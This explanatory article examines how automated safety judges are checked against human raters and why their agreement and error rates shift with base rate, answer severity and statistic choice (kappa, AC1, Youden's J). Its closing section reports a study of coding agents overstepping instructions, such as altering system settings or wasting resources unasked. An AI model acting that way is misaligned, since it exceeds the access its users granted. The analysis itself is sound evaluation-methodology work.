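# Why automated safety judges disagree with human raters differently from one model to another

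## How automated safety judges are checked against human raters

An automated safety judge is a language model or a specially trained classifier that labels another model's answers as harmful or harmless. Researchers and AI companies rely on judges because safety tests produce far more answers than people can read. A typical test sends a model several hundred dangerous requests, such as requests for malware or election disinformation, and the score is the share of requests the model complied with. To check a judge, researchers ask people to label a sample of the same answers and count how often their labels match the judge's. They usually do this once, then use the judge on every model they want to score.

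### What a judge does

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, describes the standard procedure. The model under test, or graded model, receives a request and writes an answer. The judge then receives that answer with a rubric, which is a written definition of what counts as harmful, and returns one of two verdicts: harmful or not harmful. The share of answers with a harmful verdict is the reported rate, and it usually becomes the headline number. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark of 510 harmful requests, write it as a formula:

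reported rate = (1/N) × Σ c(xᵢ, y)

Here N is the number of answers, xᵢ is one answer, y is the requested behavior, and c is the judge, which gives 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The result is called the attack success rate because many of the requests are jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

Whether an answer counts as harmful depends on the rubric. Under the HarmBench rubric, from Mazeika and colleagues, a vague or very short answer doesn't count. A full answer counts even if it carries a warning, and code counts even if it has errors, because they wanted to measure a model's willingness separately from its skill. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) uses a stricter test that requires harmful content to be operationally useful. A keylogger with a fatal bug would therefore count as harmful under HarmBench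 but arguably not under this test.

Even the wording of a judge's prompt can change the results. Zhang wrote twelve prompts that share one definition of harm and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use each one to judge six models' answers to 400 HarmBench requests. The reported rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3, depending on the prompt, but varied by only about two percentage points for GPT-4.1. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which wording is most accurate, but it does show that a change in the judge can affect one model's rate much more than another's.

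Some judges are general-purpose models that get the rubric in their prompt. Others are classifiers, usually smaller models trained further only to label. Meta's Llama Guard is an early example. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) also try the newer Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard in *MultiBreak*.

To build their classifier, Mazeika and colleagues collected human labels for 600 answers and adjusted a GPT-4 prompt until its verdicts matched the human majority well. Then they generated 10,000 to 15,000 new answers, labeled them with both GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model, and added the answers on which the two differed to a training pool. They retrained the small model on the pool and repeated the cycle 15 times. The classifier therefore learned to apply the rubric as GPT-4 did, and human labels influenced it only through the original 600 answers. They trained their own classifier partly because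 a commercial model can change without notice, which would change its labels for the same answers (judge drift).

### How judges became standard

The practice spread quickly in 2023, when Zheng and colleagues found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that strong models' judgments matched human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. But their raters judged the quality of chatbot answers, not whether the answers were harmful.

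Two safety benchmarks published in 2024 measured how often automated judges agreed with human labels. The HarmBench classifier matched the human labels on 93.2% of answers, compared with 88.4% for an existing GPT-4 judge. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) found 90.7% agreement for Llama 3 70B, a general model that they gave a custom prompt.

The use of language models as judges then grew quickly. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analyzed 3,334 conference papers on text generation of all kinds. Fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used a language model as judge. In 2025, 46% did, while 43% used human evaluation, and only 16% of that year's papers compared the judge with people. In safety research, Pan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-SafetyBench*, list eight benchmarks, including their own, and six of them use a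 language model as judge for at least part of the scoring. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) reports results on ten safety benchmarks, all scored by GPT-4.1 mini.

Studies often check automated judges against only a few human raters, or none. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies, of which 13 had no human evaluators and 21 had between one and four. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) point out in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that nobody has established how much agreement is enough for an automated judge to replace human raters.

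### The two-by-two table

Suppose a person and a judge both label the same 100 answers.

| | Judge: harmful | Judge: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: harmful | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Human: harmless | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

The base rate is the true share of harmful answers according to the human labels, which is 20%. The reported rate is the share that the judge flags, which is 23%. The two rates are close only because the 5 harmful answers the judge missed partly offset its 8 false alarms.

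Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. Specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes, here 72 out of 80, or 90%. Percent agreement is the share of all answers that the judge and the human label the same way, here 15 plus 72 out of 100, or 87%. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, here 0.65. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that flags answers at random has a J of about 0. A judge that passes everything also has a J of 0, although it would agree with the human on 80% of these answers. Balanced accuracy is J rescaled to run from 0 to 1, here 0.825.

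Here, "positive" means harmful, a convention that *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) states explicitly. A false positive is a safe response that the judge flags as harmful, and a false negative is a harmful response that it misses. The two terms swap meanings if a paper treats a safe answer or a refusal as the positive case, so it's worth checking each paper's definition before comparing error rates.

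Chao and colleagues compared six judges on the same 300 answers. Their published error rates imply that 110 of the answers were harmful, a base rate of 37%. We can use these figures to calculate the share of answers each judge would have reported as harmful.

| Judge | Percent agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 56.0% | 90.9% | 35.8% | 0.27 | 74% |
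| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 39.1% | 91.0% | 0.30 | 20% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 87.3% | 73.2% | 0.60 | 49% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 89.1% | 86.8% | 0.76 | 41% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 90.9% | 90.0% | 0.81 | 40% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 94.5% | 88.4% | 0.83 | 42% |

Llama Guard and the HarmBench classifier differ by only six points in their agreement with human raters, but Llama Guard would have given about half the true rate and the HarmBench classifier a rate one third too high. These are 2024 judges and better ones exist now, but the same arithmetic applies to any judge.

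The HarmBench classifier also scored much lower here than in its own check, 78.3% against 93.2%. The two checks used different answers and raters, and a third of the 300 items here were benign examples that Chao and colleagues picked because they resemble harmful ones. The 93.2% was probably inflated, since Mazeika and colleagues had used the same 600 answers to tune the prompt behind the classifier. They had also picked those answers in pairs, one that their classifier flagged and one that it passed. This gives the check enough harmful answers, but few of the models being graded produce such an even mix.

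### Where the human label comes from

The simplest check compares the judge's verdicts with one person's labels. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, one annotator labelled 185 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample deliberately included extra unsafe answers. Agreement between the annotator and the judge was high, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.86.

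A majority vote among several raters is a more reliable reference than one rater's label. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect research integrity, three people labelled each of 1,000 answers. As judges, GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority label on 90.8% of answers and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91.5%. Agreement was lowest on prompts with a covert framing, where the three people also agreed least with each other, so some of the apparent judge error on those prompts reflects human disagreement. Other teams use adjudication, in which someone settles the cases where raters differ. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* has adjudicated labels for 2,869 answers, with a kappa of 0.751 between the human raters.

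Sometimes the reference labels come only partly from humans. Pan and colleagues have five models vote on each answer and send it to people only when the vote splits three to two. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a study of Chinese-language safety judges, models helped produce the reference labels and three experts audited samples of them.

In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts labelled 700 answers to jailbreak prompts and gave the same label to 93.4% of them. GPT-4o, used as a judge, agreed with one expert on 92.5% of the answers and with the other on 88.5%, so its apparent accuracy differed by four percentage points depending on whose labels counted as correct.

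The spread is wider among ordinary raters. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) used 350 chatbot conversations that 112 people had each rated for safety. GPT-4's correlation with the group average was about 0.6, which was higher than the median rater's (0.51) but lower than that of three randomly chosen people averaged together (0.72).

When Movva and colleagues split the raters at random into two halves, the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.95, so noise in the human ratings is unlikely to explain GPT-4's disagreements with the majority. The disagreements also followed a pattern. GPT-4 rated as safe 27 conversations that most people found unsafe, and in 17 of those the chatbot had given bland advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal matter. It flagged 21 that most people found safe, mostly because of a stereotype or because the chatbot had replied neutrally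 to something hateful. Neither GPT-4 nor the majority is obviously wrong. The human label is a reference point, and a different group of people with different instructions would have produced a somewhat different one.

A judge with this pattern would be too lenient on a model that gives a lot of advice and too harsh on one that responds mildly to hateful users, even if its overall agreement with human raters was the same for both.

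### Why one agreement figure may not hold for the next model

A judge's 90% agreement with people on one model's answers may be a poor guide to its agreement on the next model's. The next model may be harmful more or less often, which changes how many chances the judge has to miss something or raise a false alarm. It may also write differently, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* argues that existing checks don't account for this. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, Google's guidance on judges includes a related warning that if most items in a test set are fine, a lenient judge will look accurate while failing to catch the bad ones.

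A judge's agreement with people can vary widely depending on which model it is judging. Song and colleagues found that one GPT judge agreed with people on 13% of the answers from a small DeepSeek model and 91% of those from GPT-4.1 mini, while Llama Guard's agreement stayed between 77% and 93% across five models. The type of request also matters. *Who Judges the Judges?* measures how often judges conflict with the reference labels in each category of harm. On plain questions, 40 of the 49 combinations of judge and category had a conflict rate below 8%. When the questions were reworded as attacks, every judge but one conflicted with the labels on 14% to 24% of answers in every category.

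*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) offers a more controlled comparison because the judge (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), the human annotator and the tasks stay the same. The AI agent being graded answers each of 855 requests twice, once with an empty memory and once with a memory of earlier work.

| | Empty memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers: flagged / missed | 79 / 4 | 175 / 2 |
| Harmless answers: flagged / passed | 35 / 737 | 112 / 566 |
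| Percent agreement | 95.4% | 86.7% |
| Sensitivity | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Specificity | 95.5% | 83.5% |
| Base rate | 9.7% | 20.7% |
| Reported rate | 13.3% | 33.6% |

The judge agreed with the human annotator on 95.4% of the empty-memory answers, so a check limited to those answers would have given little reason to worry. With memory switched on, the judge caught almost all of the harmful answers but raised three times as many false alarms. There was only one annotator, and a second might have agreed with the judge on some of those 112 false alarms. Memory increased the rate of harmful answers by 11 percentage points according to the human labels and by 20 according to the judge.

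## One judge and two models: how the base rate changes agreement and the direction of error

In the memory experiment, the base rate and the judge's false-alarm rate rose together. Either change can affect how well a judge agrees with people and how far its reported rate is from the true rate. A hypothetical case in which the judge stays the same shows the effect of the base rate alone.

### The same judge on a safe model and an unsafe one

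Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, so it flags four in five harmful answers and wrongly flags one in fifty harmless ones. Model A gives harmful answers 2% of the time, as a well-trained model might on direct requests. Model B gives them 40% of the time, as a model might under a successful attack. Each model answers 10,000 requests.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
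| Harmful answers: flagged / missed | 160 / 40 | 3,200 / 800 |
| Harmless answers: flagged / passed | 196 / 9,604 | 120 / 5,880 |
| Base rate | 2.0% | 40.0% |
| Reported rate | 3.6% | 33.2% |
| Percent agreement | 97.6% | 90.8% |

The judge agrees with people more often on Model A than on Model B, but its estimate of A's rate has a much larger relative error. It overstates A's rate by nearly 80% and understates B's by 17%. More than half of the answers it flags from A are false alarms, compared with fewer than 4% of those it flags from B.

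Percent agreement is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how common harmful and harmless answers are:

percent agreement = sensitivity × base rate + specificity × (1 − base rate)

On Model A, specificity gets 98% of the weight in percent agreement, so the 97.6% barely reflects whether the judge can spot harm. A judge that passed every answer would score 98%, slightly better than this one. Cohen's kappa is lower for A (0.56) than for B (0.80), while percent agreement and Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected statistic, are both higher for A.

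### Where the error changes sign

The reported rate has two parts, the harmful answers that the judge catches and the harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

reported rate = sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)

For Model A this gives 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.98, or 3.56%. For Model B it gives 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.02 × 0.60, or 33.2%. Subtracting the base rate leaves the signed error, which is positive when the judge overcounts harm and negative when it undercounts:

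signed error = (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) − (1 − sensitivity) × base rate

The first term is false alarms and the second is misses, both as shares of all answers. On Model A, false alarms add 1.96 points and misses remove 0.4, for an error of about +1.6 points. On Model B, false alarms add 1.2 points and misses remove 8, for an error of −6.8 points. The judge is equally strict with both models, but the errors differ because Model A produces very few harmful answers to miss and thousands of harmless ones to flag by mistake.

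Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, uses the same formula to study how different follow-up prompts change a model's answers. Crayton notes that a scorer with equal error rates in two conditions can still be more biased in one than in the other, and traces the algebra to epidemiology, where Bross described in 1954 how errors in classifying people distort comparisons between groups.

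The two kinds of error cancel at one particular base rate:

base rate with no net error = (1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)]

This judge's false alarms and misses cancel out when the true harm rate is 0.02 / 0.22, or about 9%. It overcounts harm on any model below that rate and undercounts it on any model above. At that rate, 10,000 answers would produce about 182 false alarms and 182 misses. The reported rate would be right even though the judge had mislabeled about 364 answers, so a correct total on one model is weak evidence that the judge is good.

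In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive the same threshold for judges that mark answers correct or incorrect. Their example judge wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. It would overstate the accuracy of any model that is right less than 75% of the time and understate the accuracy of any model that is right more often than that.

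The crossing point depends only on the ratio between the two error rates, so good judges can have very different crossing points. The error rates that Chao and colleagues published for their six judges imply crossing points of about 13% for Llama Guard, 52% for GPT-4 and 68% for Llama 3 70B. At those error rates, even Llama 3 70B, the best of the six, would give a model with a true rate of 5% a score of about 16%. The score would probably be lower on an ordinary test, which would contain fewer of the harmless look-alikes that make false alarms more likely.

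### How much of the gap survives

Rearranging the formula for the reported rate gives a straight line:

reported rate = (1 − specificity) + J × base rate

J is Youden's J, which here is 0.80 + 0.98 − 1 = 0.78. A model that never gave a harmful answer would still score 2%, and one that always did would score 80%. Each extra percentage point in the true rate of harmful answers adds only 0.78 points to the score.

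The constant 2% cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so the reported gap between two models is J times the true gap. The true gap between Models A and B is 38 points, and the reported gap is 0.78 × 38 = 29.6 points. Model B is harmful 20 times as often as Model A, but its reported rate is only about nine times as high, so the ratio is distorted more than the gap.

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) use this result to argue for choosing judges by J, since a judge with a higher J preserves more of the real difference between models. As long as J is positive and the same for both models, the judge will still rank them correctly, apart from sampling noise, so someone who only wants to know which model is safer could accept a shrunken gap.

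But the result requires the judge to have the same sensitivity and specificity on both models. Collot and colleagues list this assumption among their limitations and note that it can fail if judges favor their own answers or those of related models. It can fail badly. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that one judge had a J of 0.53 on one model's biology answers and 0.18 on another's.

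### When the harm itself is different

A judge can have different error rates on two models without favoring either. Suppose it catches 95% of blatant harm, such as step-by-step instructions for a weapon, but only 50% of borderline harm, such as a vague outline with warnings attached. Its overall sensitivity then depends on each model's mix of blatant and borderline harm. If 80% of a model's harmful answers are blatant, sensitivity is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.86. If only 20% are blatant, it is 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.59.

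If both models have the same base rate, 20%, and specificity stays at 0.98, the judge reports 18.8% for the blatant model and 13.4% for the borderline one, a gap of more than five points even though their true rates are equal. If the borderline model's true rate rose to 25%, its reported rate would be 16.3%, so it would still look safer than the blatant model despite being harmful more often. The judge would rank the two incorrectly until the borderline model's true rate exceeded about 29%. A difference in base rate alone could not cause this reversal.

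The reported rate is supposed to count harmful answers under a single definition, but here it depends on both how many there are and how obvious they are. Whether the borderline model is more dangerous is a separate question. Its harmful answers are milder, and a developer might reasonably prefer them.

In *BingoGuard*, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) measured how much the severity of a harmful answer affects whether real judges flag it. They had language models write harmful answers at four levels of severity, and people checked the level of each of the 988 answers in the test set. For privacy violations, for example, level 1 covers discussion, level 2 general instructions, level 3 detailed instructions and level 4 instructions that someone could act on. For four of the judges, the table shows the share of answers each one flagged at each level.

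| Judge | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 10.2% | 46.4% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
| WildGuard | 6.5% | 50.0% | 86.0% | 83.4% |
| ShieldGemma | 14.7% | 69.9% | 93.6% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 21.1% | 68.5% | 93.4% | 93.3% |

These are older judges, and the level 1 figures probably exaggerate the problem. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that other safety policies might treat their level 1 answers as safe, in which case a judge that passes them is applying a different rule, not making an error. But the difference between levels 2 and 4 is large enough to matter. Using GPT-4o's figures, sensitivity would be 88% for a model whose harmful answers were 80% level 4 and 20% level 2, and 73% if the mix were reversed. This 15-point drop is smaller than the one in the invented example, but it also occurs without any change in the judge.

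### The spectrum effect in medicine

Medical researchers have studied this problem since 1978, when Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that studies with too narrow a range of patients could misrepresent how a test performs in practice. Doctors now call it the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, give the example of a pregnancy test evaluated at an antenatal clinic. Most of the women there are clearly pregnant or accompanying someone who is, so the test looks excellent. It would do worse in the wider community, where some women are in the first days of pregnancy.

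They explain that many conditions vary by degree, and doctors draw a line somewhere on the scale. Doctors diagnose diabetes, for example, at a certain level of blood glucose. Every measurement has some error, and a small error can push a patient across the line only if the patient was already close to it. The more patients a group has near the line, the more mistakes the test will make. Harm in a model's answers plausibly works the same way. A plain refusal and a complete recipe for a nerve agent are both far from the line, so few judges would confuse them.

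Usher-Smith and colleagues also ran simulations that separate this effect from the base rate. In two simulated populations, 20% of people had the disease. The test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% when many people were close to the diagnostic threshold, compared with 98% and 99% when most were clearly ill or clearly well. Since the base rate was the same, the whole difference came from how people were spread along the scale.

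In another simulation, everyone shifted along the scale together, and this time both the base rate and the error rates changed. As the disease became rarer, the remaining cases were milder, so sensitivity fell, while more of the healthy people were far from the line, so specificity rose. A model's answers could follow this pattern if safety training made them all somewhat milder. The judge would then see fewer harmful answers and catch a smaller share of them.

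Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013), in *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, looked at 23 meta-analyses of medical diagnostic tests and found that sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with the base rate in eight of them. Specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, but sensitivity showed no consistent pattern. They think the cause is usually something like the mix of patients, which affects both the base rate and the error rates. A judge's sensitivity therefore may not consistently rise or fall with a model's base rate.

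Features other than severity can also change a test's error rates. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, define the spectrum effect as any difference in sensitivity or specificity that depends on the patient's characteristics or the disease's features. Among 1,781 women who had cervical smear tests, they found that age and study setting both affected the test's error rates.

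For a safety judge, one such feature could be the answer's topic. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges label GPT-4o mini's answers in English and in five translations. Claude Haiku 4.5's safety verdicts matched across languages 94% of the time for requests about violence, crime and similar subjects, but only 80% of the time for requests about regulated advice and automated decisions. Unlike the other judges, Haiku also called most answers in the second group unsafe. Without human labels, it is unclear whether Haiku or the other judges were right. But if Haiku was too strict about advice, it would overcount harm most for the models that give the most advice.

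### Telling the two causes apart

If two models differ only in their base rate, a judge that does better than chance can shrink the reported gap between them but can't enlarge or reverse it. So if the reported gap is larger than the true one, or points the other way, the judge's error rates must differ between the models, unless the discrepancy is sampling noise.

The memory experiment is an example of this, since the judge reported a rise of 20 points where the human labels showed 11. If the base rate had risen as it did but the judge's error rates had stayed as they were on the empty-memory answers, the judge would have reported a rise of 10 points, slightly less than the true one, and percent agreement would have stayed at 95.4%. The actual fall to 86.7% therefore came entirely from the change in error rates, mainly the drop in specificity. This calculation requires human labels from both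 conditions, because the judge's verdicts alone don't show the base rate or the judge's errors.

Changing the definition of harm can look like either cause, even though the answers stay the same. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts and answers into five levels of severity and then moved the line between safe and unsafe. Their strict definition counts only the benign level as safe, while their loose one counts only the two most severe levels as unsafe. They scored judges by F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. On model answers, Qwen3Guard's F1 differed by 14.8% between its best and worst definitions, even after they adjusted its cut-off for each one.

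They take this as evidence that judges adapt poorly when the definition changes, but the base rate could account for much of the drop. Half of their examples are benign and the rest are spread evenly over the other four levels, so moving from the strict definition to the loose one cuts the share of harmful examples from 50% to 25%. If a judge had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 under both definitions, its F1 would fall from 0.90 to 0.82, a drop of 9%. If both were 0.80, the drop would be 17%.

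## Which agreement statistic suits safety judging

Like F1, percent agreement and Cohen's kappa change with the base rate even when the judge stays the same. They can move in opposite directions, as they did for the example judge (sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.98) on Models A and B. The same judge can therefore look excellent or nearly useless, depending on which statistic researchers publish.

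### Three ways to correct for chance

Two raters who hand out labels at random will still agree on some answers. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both subtract an estimate of this chance agreement, then rescale what is left so that perfect agreement scores 1:

kappa or AC1 = (percent agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

They differ only in how they estimate chance. For kappa, it is the agreement that the judge and the human would reach if each kept their own share of harmful labels but scattered them at random:

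chance agreement for kappa = base rate × reported rate + (1 − base rate) × (1 − reported rate)

For AC1, it depends on q, the average of the base rate and the reported rate:

chance agreement for AC1 = 2 × q × (1 − q)

A third statistic, PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa), always sets chance agreement at one half. The formula then simplifies to:

PABAK = 2 × percent agreement − 1

PABAK is therefore just percent agreement on a different scale.

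On Model A, the base rate is 2% and the reported rate is 3.56%. Chance agreement for kappa is 0.02 × 0.0356 + 0.98 × 0.9644 = 0.946, which gives a kappa of 0.56. For AC1, q (the mean of the two rates) is 2.78% and chance agreement is 0.054, which gives an AC1 of 0.975.

The two chance estimates, 0.946 and 0.054, add up to almost exactly 1, as they always do when the two raters label about the same share of items harmful. As one label becomes dominant, chance agreement rises toward 1 for kappa and falls toward 0 for AC1. Gwet assumes that raters guess only on some items, and treats an uneven split of labels as a sign that they guessed on few. AC1 is therefore close to percent agreement whenever harm is rare.

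The table adds two judges that ignore the answers altogether, one that never flags anything and one that flags everything.

| | Example judge, Model A | Example judge, Model B | Never flags, Model A | Always flags, Model A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 97.6% | 90.8% | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| PABAK | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.96 | −0.96 |
| AC1 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 | −0.96 |
| Kappa | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
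| Youden's J | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |

The judge that never flags anything scores higher than the example judge on percent agreement, PABAK and AC1 (0.980 against 0.975 before rounding). The judge that flags everything is equally uninformative, but its AC1 is −0.96. Kappa and J are zero for both, because both ignore the answers. When harm is rare, a high AC1 mostly shows that the judge passes most answers, as a dangerously lenient judge also would.

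### The prevalence paradox

Kappa has a different weakness, which is easier to see when we write it in terms of J:

kappa = 2 × J × base rate × (1 − base rate) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa always has the same sign as J and is zero only when J is zero, but its size depends heavily on the base rate. For the example judge, kappa is 0.80 at a base rate of 40%, 0.56 at 2%, 0.27 at 0.5% and 0.07 at 0.1%, even though the judge's error rates stay the same. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this problem in their 1990 paper *High agreement but low kappa*, and researchers now call it the prevalence paradox.

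The low kappa reflects a real problem, which is that nearly all of the judge's flags are wrong when the base rate is 0.1%. At that rate, 10,000 answers contain 10 harmful ones. The judge catches 8 of them and wrongly flags about 200 harmless ones. This matters a great deal to someone who has to read every flagged answer, but the low kappa would mislead someone who wants to know whether the judge can tell harmful answers from harmless ones.

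A study from outside AI safety shows how much agreement statistics can differ on real data. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained to decide which papers belonged in a literature review. Of 8,277 papers, the human screener included only 34. The model included 31 of those and wrongly included about 1,120 others.

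| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 86.4% |
| Kappa | 0.045 |
| PABAK | 0.728 |
| AC1 | 0.843 |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.8% |
| Share of included papers that belonged | 2.7% |

J is 0.78, the same as for the example judge. Yamoah and colleagues call their AC1 of 0.843 strong, but a model that rejected every paper would have had an AC1 of 0.996. AC1's chance term is calculated from q, which depends on how often both raters use each label, although they describe the term as independent of this. The formula with q reproduces their 0.843.

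The same model had a kappa of 0.875 on an earlier test set of 56 papers, 30% of which belonged in the review. If its error rates had stayed the same on the full set, the lower base rate alone would have cut kappa to about 0.12. Kappa fell further, to 0.045, because the model performed worse, wrongly including 14% of irrelevant papers, up from 5%. A reader who had only the two kappas could not separate these causes.

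### What the alternatives to kappa leave out

Many researchers avoid kappa when one label dominates because of the prevalence paradox. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) reports PABAK and AC1 instead. In one check, two people compared 100 pairs of answers in which one answer was only slightly more specific than the other. They agreed on 96 pairs, with a PABAK of 0.92 and an AC1 of 0.958. But they both preferred the more specific answer in only one pair, and in four others only one of them preferred it. Kappa would have been about 0.3. AC1 suits the paper's purpose of showing that people rarely see a clear winner in such pairs. It would be a poor measure of whether two people can agree on the exceptions, which in safety testing are usually the harmful answers.

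Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also prefer AC1 in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*. They tested whether models that describe images promote the Chinese government's official narrative, and had three experts label 200 answers on five yes-or-no questions. Pairs of experts agreed 99.0% of the time on whether the answer was in the same language as the prompt, with an AC1 of 0.99 but an average kappa of only 0.16.

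The published figures imply that the three experts gave just four "wrong language" labels in total, spread over three answers, and that two experts agreed on only one of those answers. Both statistics are accurate, because the experts almost always agreed but mostly disagreed about the few answers that any of them labeled "wrong language". Four labels are too few to judge anyone's skill at spotting such answers, so Yang and colleagues had good reason not to rely on kappa here.

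The choice of statistic matters more for their main question, whether an answer advances the official narrative. They used AC1 to compare the experts with each other, but it can also be used to compare the judge with the experts. Their main judge, Claude Opus 4.7, flagged 18 of the 41 answers that the expert majority flagged, plus 3 others. It agreed with the majority on 87% of answers, and its AC1 would be 0.82. Its kappa would be 0.51 and its J 0.42, because it missed more than half of the answers the experts flagged. It flagged 10.5% of all answers, while the expert majority flagged 20.5%.

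Yang and colleagues report that the judge's sensitivity is only 0.44, and they treat their rates as lower bounds. But their introduction summarizes the check only as 89.2% agreement with the human majority, and someone who read just that would not expect the judge to miss so much. The experts weren't a very reliable reference for this question either, since pairs of them agreed on only 65% of the answers.

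### When percent agreement makes the judge look better than people

In *Intent Laundering*, a study of safety datasets, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared a GPT-5.1 judge with the majority vote of three experts on 100 answers. They report percent agreement but no chance-corrected statistic, explaining that one label dominates the sample, which makes kappa less informative. But this makes percent agreement less informative too, since a judge that gave every answer the dominant label would score well.

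The judge agreed with the experts' majority label on 90% of answers (95% confidence interval, 83% to 95%), while pairs of experts agreed with each other on only 82%. Golchin and Wetter conclude that the judge can reliably stand in for experts. But the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the judge was compared with a majority vote, which filters out individual mistakes, while the experts were compared with one another individually.

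The published figures are enough to work out a fairer comparison. When three experts choose between two labels, they either all agree or split two to one. In a split, only one of the three pairs of experts agrees, so an average pairwise agreement of 82% means the experts split on 27% of the answers. Each split has one dissenter, so the average expert disagreed with the majority on 9% of the answers and agreed with it on 91%, slightly more than the judge's 90%.

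This version slightly favors the experts, because each expert's own vote counts toward the majority. Comparing the judge with one expert at a time would be better. We can't calculate that rate of agreement exactly, but it must lie between 81% and 88%, depending on whether the judge's errors fell on unanimous or split answers. So on safety, the judge agreed with an expert about as often as another expert would, and possibly somewhat more often.

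The experts also labeled whether the advice in each answer would work in practice. The judge agreed with the majority on 94% of answers, and pairs of experts agreed on 77%. By the same calculation, the judge agreed with a single expert on between 83% and 87% of answers, so here it did agree with the experts more than they agreed with each other.

### When kappa falls below zero

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that overstep their instructions, for example by changing system settings when the task didn't require it. Three people labeled 200 agent runs for four kinds of misbehavior, and their majority label was the reference for three judges. Each cell below gives percent agreement, then kappa.

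| Judge | Read the wrong files | Failed the instructions | Altered the environment | Wasted resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.5% / 0.85 | 72.0% / 0.37 | 92.5% / −0.01 | 93.5% / −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0% / 0.08 | 68.5% / −0.12 | 98.0% / −0.01 | 98.0% / −0.01 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.0% / −0.01 | 70.5% / −0.03 | 74.0% / −0.01 | 48.0% / 0.01 |

Do and colleagues describe agreement as strong for every category except failed instructions. They attribute the kappas near or below zero largely to the prevalence paradox, since agents rarely altered the environment or wasted resources in most tasks.

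The paradox can't fully explain these numbers. A low base rate pulls a positive kappa toward zero but can't make it negative, because kappa has the same sign as J. A negative kappa means the judge flagged runs that people had passed at a higher rate than runs that people had flagged.

On altered environments, for example, the judge and the human majority agreed on 98% of Claude's 200 runs and disagreed on four, yet kappa was −0.01. Kappa would have been clearly positive if both had flagged even one run in common, so they flagged only those four runs between them, and all of their agreement came from runs that neither flagged.

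Gemini 3 Flash, which Do and colleagues chose as their main judge, had the same problem. In the only table that fits the published figures for altered environments, one side flagged one run and the other flagged 14, again with no overlap. The figures don't show which side flagged 14, but it was probably Gemini, which flagged environment violations in up to 53% of runs in the study's main results.

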